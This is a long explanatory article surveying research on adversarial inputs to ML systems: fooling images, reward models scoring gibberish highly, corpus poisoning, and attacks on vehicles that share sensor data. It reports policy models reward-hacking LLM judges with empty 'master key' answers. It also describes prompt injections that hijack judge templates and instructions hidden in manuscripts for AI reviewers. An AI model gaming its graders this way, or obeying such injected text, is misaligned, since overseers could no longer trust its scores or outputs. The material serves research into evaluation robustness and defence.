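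For classifiers of handwritten digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the direct encoding had a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it exceeded 99% in 45 categories. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Fooling images made by following the gradient reached 99.99%.

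Many of the indirectly encoded pictures contained a feature of the target category. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Removing some copies of a repeated feature often lowered the confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier only has to learn what distinguishes one category from another, so one such feature is enough without the rest of the object. The classifier also has to divide all possible pictures among its categories, so each category may get a region far larger than its photographs occupy. A picture deep inside that region can get high confidence however strange it looks.

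Images evolved to fool one network often fooled others. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the images, though both were at least 99% confident on only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to 17% to 21%. Averaging the confidence of three networks didn't stop the attack. Within 4,000 generations, the software found images with an average confidence of at least 90% in 231 of the 1,000 categories.

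Next, the team added a category for fooling images and retrained the networks. This didn't help on handwritten digits. They repeated the cycle 15 times, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the software still found new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%.

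The ImageNet result is weaker than it looks, because the retrained network had apparently learned the style of the generator rather than how to recognise a meaningless picture. The team tested it on 70 pictures made with the same kind of encoding, which people had bred on a website by selecting the ones they liked. These pictures resembled real objects, but the network put 45 of them in the fooling category. The improvement also depended on including about seven times as many fooling images as there were photographs in an ordinary category.

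Later researchers used other generators. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes a search for pictures that fool CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. The researchers searched through the internal codes of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

### Changes that a model ignores

A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the true answer changes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls this excessive invariance. To study it, the researchers built an ImageNet classifier that can be run backwards, because it converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. A thousand of these numbers are the category scores, and the rest don't affect the answer.

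The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards on the result. This produced a picture that looked like the second one but had exactly the same 1,000 category probabilities as the first. The method worked for almost any pair of pictures. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% and 30.4% of two widely used networks. A gradient-based version of the attack exposed the same weakness in an ordinary network that can't run backwards.

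Missing training data is only part of the explanation. In a simpler test, a network had to classify points in 100 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. It got every test point right, but the researchers could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. They attribute this to the usual training loss, which falls as the model puts more probability on the correct label. If a few features are enough for that, using the others doesn't lower the loss further.

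For an attacker with no norm bound, excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity are two descriptions of the same input. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that an attacker can reach any wrongly labelled input either by starting from an input with the same true label and changing the model's answer, or by starting from an input that gets the same answer and changing the true label. In the purchasing example, a judge model that gives the same score after the price doubles is excessively invariant, and the supplier can benefit without adding a jumble of characters.

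Adversarial training, the usual defence against small changes, makes this problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits by up to 0.3 per pixel and kept those that people now labelled differently. An undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues never did, because it had been trained to keep its original answer under any change of that size. Also training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

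A better measure of distance is not an easy solution. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a measure that always places inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

### What normalisation changes

Current language models and many image models are transformers, and the theorem about ReLU networks doesn't cover them. One reason is that transformers contain normalisation layers. The most common kind, layer normalisation, shifts and rescales a list of internal values to have an average of 0 and a standard spread. It turns both (1, 3) and (10, 30) into (−1, 1), so multiplying an input by ten may change little after such a layer. An attacker also can't scale up a language model's input, because it consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list.

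In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that for idealised, infinitely wide networks without layer normalisation, trained until they stop improving, there is always some training set that makes the average output grow without limit as the input moves away from the data. Adding a single normalisation layer anywhere in such a network limits the average output for every possible input. In experiments with small networks on simple curves, those without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data indefinitely, while the outputs of the normalised ones soon levelled off.

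The guarantee depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some networks with normalisation layers can fit the training data equally well with weights that produce unlimited outputs. When normalisation does limit the scores, it removes the argument that confidence *must* approach 1, but confidence can still be high. In the two-class example, a gap of 10 gave 99.995% confidence, so a network whose scores can never differ by more than 10 could still be almost certain about static.

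*SPOOF* (2025) supports this reading. It repeated both of Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary attacks on modern image classifiers, which still gave high-confidence answers to unrecognisable pictures. ViT-B/16, a transformer with layer normalisation, was the most vulnerable and took substantially fewer queries to fool than the convolutional networks. The paper also introduces a simpler attack that changes few pixels. Retraining with fooling images as an extra category gave only partial resistance, as the attack still worked with slightly more queries.

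### Questions about missing pictures

A vision-language model answers questions about images in ordinary text, not from a fixed list of categories, so it could reply that there is no image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models do this by asking them questions about images in 20 subject areas with the images removed. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind researchers often use in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

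The invented details could be serious. Gemini 3 Pro was asked for diagnoses from medical images it had not received, with each question repeated 200 times. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than normal findings. If an upload fails, a pipeline could therefore pass on an urgent diagnosis with no error message.

High test scores don't rule out the problem. Across six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

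Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this behaviour to the training loss. A model that ignores the picture and answers from the question alone has a higher average loss than the best possible model, and the difference is exactly

I(A; V | Q)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the picture V reveals about the answer A when the question Q is already known. Suppose the picture always determines the answer to a yes-or-no question. If half the answers are "yes", ignoring the picture raises the loss by 0.69 nats per question. If 95% are "yes", the increase is only 0.20. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched pictures, so the training loss doesn't depend on how the model handles them.

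The team then asked ten smaller, openly available models 1,000 questions, each with a blank picture, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of a different kind. The models answered as though the picture supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases. These rates are probably too high, because human reviewers who checked a sample of the judge model's positive verdicts agreed with only about 60% of them. In one family of models, the rate fell as the models got larger, from 45% for the smallest to 28% for the largest.

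Their remedy, which trains the models to decline when a picture is blank or wrong, reduced the rate to between 3% and 18%. They trained one model four times, and its average rate fell from 74% to 0.4% on blank pictures but only from 38% to 24% on wrong pictures of the same kind. But that model also declined to answer 15% of questions with the right picture, up from 3%.

The training examples strongly affected what the models learned. Further training on correct pictures alone raised the share of questions with wrong pictures that the model answered from 45% to 96%. After the team added only blank pictures, the model declined on every blank picture but still answered 92% of the questions with wrong pictures. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct pictures left the rate at 77%. Similarly, a network retrained on fooling images learned to reject the kind of picture it had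 been given. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test pictures that an attacker had designed to get past the new training.

Distorted pictures cause a milder problem. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested three older models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, on pictures with five levels of distortion. The models' stated confidence fell as the distortion increased, but stayed too high for the quality of their answers.

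### Confidence in words

When a language model writes that it is 95% sure, the figure is part of its generated text and need not match the probabilities its softmax computes. Programs often have access only to the stated figure. A common measure of how useful that figure is is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

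*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four families of open models stated higher confidence in invented facts than in correct answers, with AUCs of 0.28 to 0.36 (chance is 0.5). *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on users' own devices. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% but did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.47). About 68% of its answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The factual questions were ordinary, so these figures concern confidence in general rather than confidence on strange inputs, but the model also answered confidently when a question rested on a false premise.

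Models trained to reason at length before answering have the same weakness. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that they fail on questions that have no answer.

Some models have become better at objecting to nonsense that people can recognise. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* describes a benchmark of meaningless requests. Until the third quarter of 2025, models from every company treated at least half of these requests as reasonable. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude models began to object to more than 70% of them, well ahead of the GPT and Gemini models. Language models therefore don't inevitably accept nonsense, but the benchmark only measures how often they object to a set of test prompts, and an attacker can keep trying new prompts until the model accepts one.

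## Why do automated graders, reward models and search systems score meaningless text highly?

Judge models, reward models and search engines all give a text a numerical score. For judge and reward models, the score estimates the text's quality, and for search engines it estimates how well the text fits a query. These systems learned to score from ordinary text, so their scores are fairly reliable for ordinary text but may be badly wrong for other text. A writer who can submit anything can try many texts and keep the one that scores best.

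Even a rare error is easy to find by submitting many texts. Suppose a grader wrongly passes one bad text in 1,000. Someone who submits 1,000 unrelated bad texts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999^1000). With 10,000 texts, the chance is 99.995%.

Reinforcement learning can produce meaningless text that scores highly even when nobody plans an attack. A model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If a meaningless answer happens to score well, the model starts to write it more often. Researchers call this reward hacking.

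### Ten master keys

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, encountered the problem while training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. The judge, a much larger model called Qwen2.5-72B, received each question with a reference answer and the small model's answer, and replied YES if the two matched.

The training run collapsed, and the small model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were only the words "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar openings with no solution after them. The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers correct, even though its prompt included the right answer each time.

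The team then tested ten such answers, which they call master keys: a space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted every key as the answer to every question in five test sets, about 18,000 questions in all. Three sets are mathematical: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder problems) and AIME (competition problems). The other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, cover many subjects.

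None of the keys contains an answer, so every YES is a false positive. The table shows each judge's false positive rate. Omni-Judge, General-Verifier, Multi-sub RM and the two Master-RMs were built for grading rather than general chat.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for any key and test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
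| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The averages hide large differences between datasets and between inputs. Claude 4 Sonnet passed only 0.7% of the empty answers on Multi-subject RLVR, but it accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH questions. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems but "Solution" on only 0.1%, so it would have seemed safe to anyone who tested it only with "Solution".

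New keys were also easy to find. The team searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to the known keys. One match, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K questions.

To fix the flaw, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences typically introduce a solution without giving any part of it, so the team labelled them all NO. None of them contained any of the ten keys. The team then trained two Qwen models, named Master-RMs, on the combined 180,000 examples.

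The smaller Master-RM's false positive rate averaged 0.1%, and it agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. But the 20,000 truncated answers explain only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model and the original 160,000 examples, averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untreated Qwen2.5-7B. The truncated answers mattered most in the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The team tested the repaired judges on the ten fixed keys, which is easier than facing an attacker who keeps looking for new ones.

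### Bigger judges and more votes

Larger judges were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) accepted the fewest keys, but its verdicts barely agreed with those of human graders. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models tend to solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution, instead of the answer they are supposed to grade, with the reference answer. As a partial test, the researchers removed the question from the prompt. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Many open-ended answers are also hard to grade without the question.

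The team also had judges reason step by step, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. This lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. They didn't test voting separately from step-by-step reasoning, so it's unclear which of the two raised the smaller judge's rate. Voting among one model's verdicts can only correct errors that vary from one verdict to the next, so a judge that reliably accepts a colon as an answer will still accept it after a vote.

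### Which flaw does training exploit?

A judge may have a dozen flaws, and a model in training may exploit one of them or none. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first one from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of answers the model writes per training step, which was 256 in the experiments. p is the share of those answers that consist of a given empty pattern, and FPR is the share of questions on which the judge accepts that pattern. Exposure is the product of the three, which gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. If the model writes one pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts it on 60% of questions, the exposure is about 3.1. If the model writes another pattern 1% of the time and the judge accepts it on 90% of questions, the exposure is about 2.3. Training should therefore favor the first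 pattern, even though the second is the worse flaw in the judge.

The small model in the study almost never wrote such patterns unprompted. Only 19 of 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 tracked families, and the model never learned to exploit the judge in control runs. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in its preliminary training data. An empty pattern then took hold in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but it had the highest false positive rate (FPR) in only six.

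All 12 runs used hard problems. The training method, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each question and rewards an accepted answer according to how rare acceptance is in the group:

weight of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Here q is the share of the eight answers that the judge accepts. The weight is about 1.9 when q is 0.2 and 0.7 when q is 0.64. On a hard question, an empty answer may be the only one the judge accepts, so it changes the model far more than it would on a question where the judge accepts most answers.

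In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the previously dominant pattern. Another pattern became dominant only 10 steps later than the original had in one run, and 20 steps later in the other. Even without such a rule, a pattern that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced the first dominant one later.

Lyu and colleagues also checked two judges from 2026 on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly every pattern but accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7% of the problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of them. Newer judges can be much more resistant to the published strings, but a single remaining flaw may be enough for a model to exploit during training. The study covers only one small model and short runs, so it is unclear how often a model would find such a flaw without planted patterns. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run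 shows that this can happen.

### A contestant that ignores the question

Public rankings of language models also rely on automated judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives each model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a reference model. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. A length-controlled version of the score corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the instruction. They first tried self-praise and requests to win, such as "Pick me!". These won less than 1% of comparisons, so such statements alone were not enough to make GPT-4, the judge, prefer a response.

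The successful text exploits the template given to the judge, which lists the instruction, the two answers and the task. The text closes the field meant for the null model's answer and adds a command to ignore the preceding answers. It then adds a forged instruction to output nothing, followed by two forged empty answers. The judge tends to choose the first of two identical blank answers, so the text labels the first one as the null model's. This also works if AlpacaEval swaps the order of the real answers.

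This text alone had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. The team then put a string of characters in front of it and changed the string at random, keeping the changes that made GPT-4 favour the null model. For this they used ten instructions from a different public collection and never looked at AlpacaEval's own. The win rate rose to 86.5%, while the best verified real model at the time had 57.5%. Without the length correction, the null model's rate was 76.9%, so a correction meant to stop models from gaining by writing longer answers had raised its score.

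The same approach also scored higher than the best real model on two other rankings, with 83.0 against 82.6 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 against 8.96 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

### Instructions to the grader

The null model's text is a prompt injection, and simpler injections also work. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of judge models and security. One of these studies tested four kinds of injection on five judges. The average success rates were 50% to 68% against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A direct order to override the grading instructions worked better than one of the more elaborate attacks.

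In another study, the attackers used a small open model to find phrases of as few as four words. When they appended these phrases to a text, much larger judges, including GPT-3.5, consistently gave it the top score. Judges that grade one text at a time were more vulnerable than judges that compare two, but AlpacaEval shows that comparison isn't a dependable defence.

Some injections also have to go unnoticed by people. In 2025, some researchers were found to have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. A human reviewer may open the same file, so the instructions have to be invisible on the page, for example as white text on a white background. Software that extracts the text usually ignores its colour, so the model receives whole sentences that the human reviewer can't see.

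The author is more constrained than the dishonest supplier with the thirty-one-page bid, because the manuscript still has to persuade a human reader, and anyone who selects all the text on the page may discover the trick. An automated check could also catch it by comparing the extracted text with an image of the page. That check would pass the supplier's bid, because its instructions are in large type.

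Several different judges are harder to fool than one. Al Masoud and colleagues report that attackers got around individual defences 32% to 67% of the time, while committees of seven models with different designs cut that to between 10% and 19% at best. This is consistent with the poor results of majority voting on master keys, where all five verdicts came from a single model and shared its weaknesses. A committee costs more to run, and a 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can submit repeatedly.

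Attackers can also corrupt the judge itself. If they control 1% of its training examples, they can triple the score of any answer that contains a hidden trigger. In another study, the attackers could change only the wording of the grading criteria. The altered criteria lowered the judge's accuracy on questions about harmfulness by up to 27.9%, although the judge still did well on the benchmark used to check it. Independent evaluators rated the altered criteria as better than the originals.

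### False successes in safety tests

Safety researchers often use a judge model to decide whether an attack has made another model produce harmful text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such verdicts with 6,642 human labels. One automated judge had already marked all the labelled outputs as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges were often about as accurate as a coin flip.

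One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes random changes to a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. The attacker wants harmful text and isn't trying to fool the judge, but with so many tries, the search also finds the judge's false positives. Similarly, if a grader wrongly passes 0.1% of bad texts, at least one of 10,000 will almost certainly pass. The paper found that such errors account for a disproportionate share of Best-of-N's reported success. It recommends multiplying reported success rates by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm.

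Because the human labels cover only outputs that a judge had flagged, they reveal little about harmful outputs that judges miss.

### Gibberish that reward models prefer

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built an automatic way to find bad answers that such a model scores highly. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking language model by reinforcement learning with this reward:

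R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

R₁ is the score that the target reward model gives to answer y for prompt x, and R₂ is the score from a second reward model. T(x) is the average score that the target gives to an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt. The constant C keeps the attacker's reward low until its answer scores above T(x). Above that threshold, the reward is highest for answers that the second model scores very badly, because λ is well above 1 (the team tried 8, 10 and 12). Two reward models that give similar scores to ordinary answers often give different scores to strange ones, so a large gap is a sign that the answer is both unusual and bad.

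The team attacked three leading reward models. Human raters confirmed that the attack worked in 100% of the sampled cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. An older method that swaps words for synonyms succeeded 13% to 20% of the time. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model favored long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model favored answers without punctuation.

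Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to a reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better. They retrained the model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. The main benefit was stability, since the best result was only slightly better than before in an experiment where the team could measure true quality.

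The method took about three times as much computing as ordinary training, and adding more than about 1,000 adversarial answers made the results worse. It also can't find an answer that both reward models overrate, because it rewards disagreement between them.

Adv-RM's attacker writes mostly readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) drops the readability restriction. In one version of its attack, a language model writes an ordinary answer, a fixed random table replaces each token with another from the same vocabulary, and the reward model scores the resulting gibberish. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well after the replacement. The attacker needs the reward model's scores but not its weights.

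The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The table shows the average scores it gave across 100 prompts.

| Text | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attacker's gibberish before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Attacker's gibberish after training | +43.78 | 100% |

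One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. It scored +43.75, compared with +30.63 for GPT-5's story. The attack also beat GPT-5 about 93% of the time on a second reward model built on Qwen3.

The low scores for random tokens show that the reward model rates nearly all gibberish poorly, so an attacker has to search for the exceptions. A developer who tests the model on random nonsense will therefore see reassuringly low scores and could miss those exceptions. ReLU networks behave differently, because their confidence rises in almost every direction far from the data.

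The exceptions can be narrow. In another version of the attack, Zhang and colleagues scored truncated responses. The average score was above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens but only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's.

### One passage for many searches

Many search systems, including those that fetch documents for language models, compare meanings instead of words. One network turns the query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for each passage. As *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) sets out, the system typically measures similarity by the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

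sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

A search system returns the passages most similar to the query. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds a few passages to the collection, written so that the system returns them for many queries.

The average of a passage embedding's dot products with many query embeddings equals its dot product with the average query embedding. An attacker who has a sample of typical queries can therefore average their embeddings and search for a string of tokens whose embedding scores well against that average.

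For example, three queries might have the embeddings (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), each with an honest passage that has the same embedding. If the system scores passages by dot product, the honest passages score 10, 8 and 10 on their own queries. A crafted passage with the embedding (4, 4) scores 16 on all three, so it ranks first every time, even though the honest passages are closer in meaning to the first and third queries.

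Part of that advantage comes from the larger numbers in the crafted embedding. Some systems prevent this by rescaling every embedding to the same length. With passages rescaled to length 1, the honest ones score 3.16, 2.83 and 3.16, while the crafted one scores 2.83 on each query, so it ties on the middle query and loses on the other two. After rescaling, a single passage can dominate only if the queries lie close together or the honest passages fit them poorly. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, which gives the attacker more directions to try.

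Earlier attacks needed a separate passage for each query. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) optimised a small number of passages against a set of training queries, and the search systems also returned them for queries outside that set. The passages still worked in collections on other subjects, such as financial documents and online forums. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know what people will ask, or even have queries from the same field.

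*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes an attack that needs no queries. It starts from a genuine document that ranks highly and produces a new one that shares as few tokens with it as possible but has nearly the same embedding. This reverses the norm-bounded problem, because the attacker changes the text as much as possible while keeping the model's internal representation almost fixed. The resulting documents are nonsensical, but they are statistically similar enough to natural text that automatic detection is difficult.

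A nonsensical document can push better results out of the top places, but it conveys no message. An attacker must include legible text to plant a false claim or an instruction for a language model that reads the search results, and must still keep the passage's embedding close to those of the queries. The payload constraint applies here too, although the rest of the passage can be gibberish.

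## What happens when machines exchange signals that people cannot read?

A person who looked at the supplier's bid, or at the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers, would have known at once that something was wrong. But some machines exchange data that a person couldn't judge by looking at it. Vehicles can send each other numbers from inside their recognition networks, and a language model that has read a text can pass on its stored internal state instead of the text. Yet most research on attacking these signals still limits how far the attacker may change them.

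### How vehicles share what they detect

A car's sensors can't detect a pedestrian behind a parked lorry, but those of a car coming the other way might. In collaborative perception, vehicles, drones or roadside units share sensor data to fill such gaps. Sending raw sensor readings takes a lot of bandwidth, and sending only a finished list of objects loses detail. Most current systems therefore send something in between, called a feature map. The process has four steps, which the vehicles repeat 10 to 20 times a second:

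1. Encoding: each vehicle's network converts its laser or camera readings into a grid that covers the surroundings as seen from above. Each cell of the grid holds a list of numbers that summarise what the sensors picked up there.
2. Transmission: the vehicle broadcasts the grid, and the receiver shifts and rotates it to fit its own position.
3. Fusion: the receiver combines the grids it has received with its own, for example by averaging them cell by cell.
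4. Detection: the rest of the receiver's network turns the combined grid into a list of objects, each with a position, a type and a confidence.

If vehicles shared lists of detected objects, an attacker could send a list with a car in the wrong place. False feature maps are harder to construct because they have to produce the intended error after the receiver combines them with accurate ones.

### One false message among several

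*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested such an attack on simulated drones viewing objects on a table, and on vehicles with laser scans simulated from real driving data. All the vehicles ran the same network, and the attacker knew its weights. The attacker could change each number in its own feature map by at most 0.1, and used gradients to find changes that hid real objects and created false ones.

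The table shows average precision (AP) for vehicles, on a scale from 0 to 100. AP is high when a detector finds most of the real objects and reports few false ones. The last column is for a version that combines messages by their median instead of their mean.

| Vehicles, including the attacker | AP without attack | AP under attack | AP under attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
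| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 86.3 |

Random changes of the same size had no effect. The attack weakened as more honest vehicles joined, because each message counted for less in the average. It became stronger again with several attackers. Among four vehicles, two attackers who planned their changes together reduced AP to 28.3, and three reduced it to 12.1.

Honest vehicles dilute the attack only because of the norm bound. If a receiver averages n messages, a change of δ in one of them moves the average by δ/n, so an attacker with no bound can multiply the change by n and cancel the dilution. A median is more robust. If four honest vehicles send the values 2, 3, 3 and 4 for some cell and the attacker sends 1,000, the mean is 202.4 but the median is still 3. As long as attackers are in the minority, the median stays within the range of the honest values. But vehicles in different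 places detect different things, so that range can be wide enough to allow a harmful error. The median also discards useful information. With six vehicles and no attack, it lowered AP from 92.9 to 90.8.

Adversarial training worked very well within the bound. After training against one attacker, a group of four vehicles scored 90.0 under attack, as high as an ordinary network scores when it isn't attacked. The score fell to 75.3 when three of the four vehicles were attackers, but training against three attackers raised it to 88.5. Tu and colleagues didn't test these networks on changes larger than 0.1.

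Attackers who didn't know the weights did much worse. An attack designed on a separately trained copy of the network reduced AP only from 82.2 to 81.3 with two vehicles, because two networks trained for the same task can arrange their internal numbers quite differently. When the attacker eavesdropped on real messages and trained the copy to produce similar ones, AP fell to 72.5. Keeping the weights secret is a weak protection in a fleet where every car runs the same network, since anyone who controls one car can inspect them.

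### Fleets with different sensors

Cars from different manufacturers have different sensors and networks, so a receiver needs a way to translate their feature maps into its own format. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, attacked five such systems. They allowed each number in the attacker's message to change by

|δᵢ| ≤ ε · max(|fᵢ|, average of |f|)

where f is the receiver's own feature map. With ε = 1, the attacker can change a number by as much as the receiver's own value at that position, or by the average value if that is larger.

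Earlier attacks searched for a new change for every frame. The strongest version took 2.3 to 28.6 seconds per frame on a small computer built for robots, but the vehicles exchange new data every tenth of a second. It also required the correct positions of all the objects. Wang and colleagues instead trained a network in advance to produce harmful changes directly, using a copy of the victim's system. Their attack, HetPoison, takes the vehicles' current broadcasts as input and needs about 2 milliseconds per frame.

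The table shows AP on simulated driving scenes, here on a scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 1.

| System | Method of translation | No attack | Random noise | HetPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | Small adapter networks | 0.899 | 0.716 | 0.063 |
| UniTrans | A transformer | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.128 |
| HEAL | Sender trained to match a common format | 0.866 | 0.744 | 0.200 |
| CodeFilling | A fixed codebook | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.709 |
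| GenComm | Receiver regenerates the map from a short summary | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.768 |

On STAMP, HEAL and CodeFilling, HetPoison did more damage than the slow search, which used 500 gradient steps per frame. In these systems the gradient is zero for over 99% of the numbers in the attacker's message. The search therefore altered only the cells where an object was, and the network still reported the object because of the neighbouring cells, whereas HetPoison altered those cells too. On GenComm the slow search was much stronger and reduced AP to 0.369, but it took far too long for live use.

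HetPoison also made the network miss objects that the receiver had detected with its own sensors alone, including 39% of them on HEAL and 51% on STAMP. False detections fell below their normal level, so there was no increase in phantom objects to serve as a warning sign. On recordings from two real vehicles and two roadside units, AP on HEAL fell from 0.744 to 0.290. Replacing the attacker's message with zeros changed AP by at most 0.011 on any system, so the harm came from the false data and not from the loss of a useful sensor.

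CodeFilling resisted the attack because of its message format. The sender replaces its features with the closest entries in a fixed codebook and transmits only their index numbers, so many changes disappear in the rounding. Wang and colleagues also let an attacker choose any entries, with no norm bound, and AP still fell only to 0.686. A restrictive format can therefore limit the damage even from an attacker who may send any valid message. However, the attacker's messages were found by a search, and a better search might lower AP further.

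### Checking whether the others agree

A receiver can compare the messages with what its own sensors show. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proposed ROBOSAC, a method that assumes honest collaborators will mostly confirm what a car already detects. The car first lists objects using only its own sensors, then makes a second list that adds messages from a few randomly chosen collaborators. If the two lists are similar enough, the car uses the second one. Otherwise it tries another random group, and after a set number of failures it relies on its own sensors.

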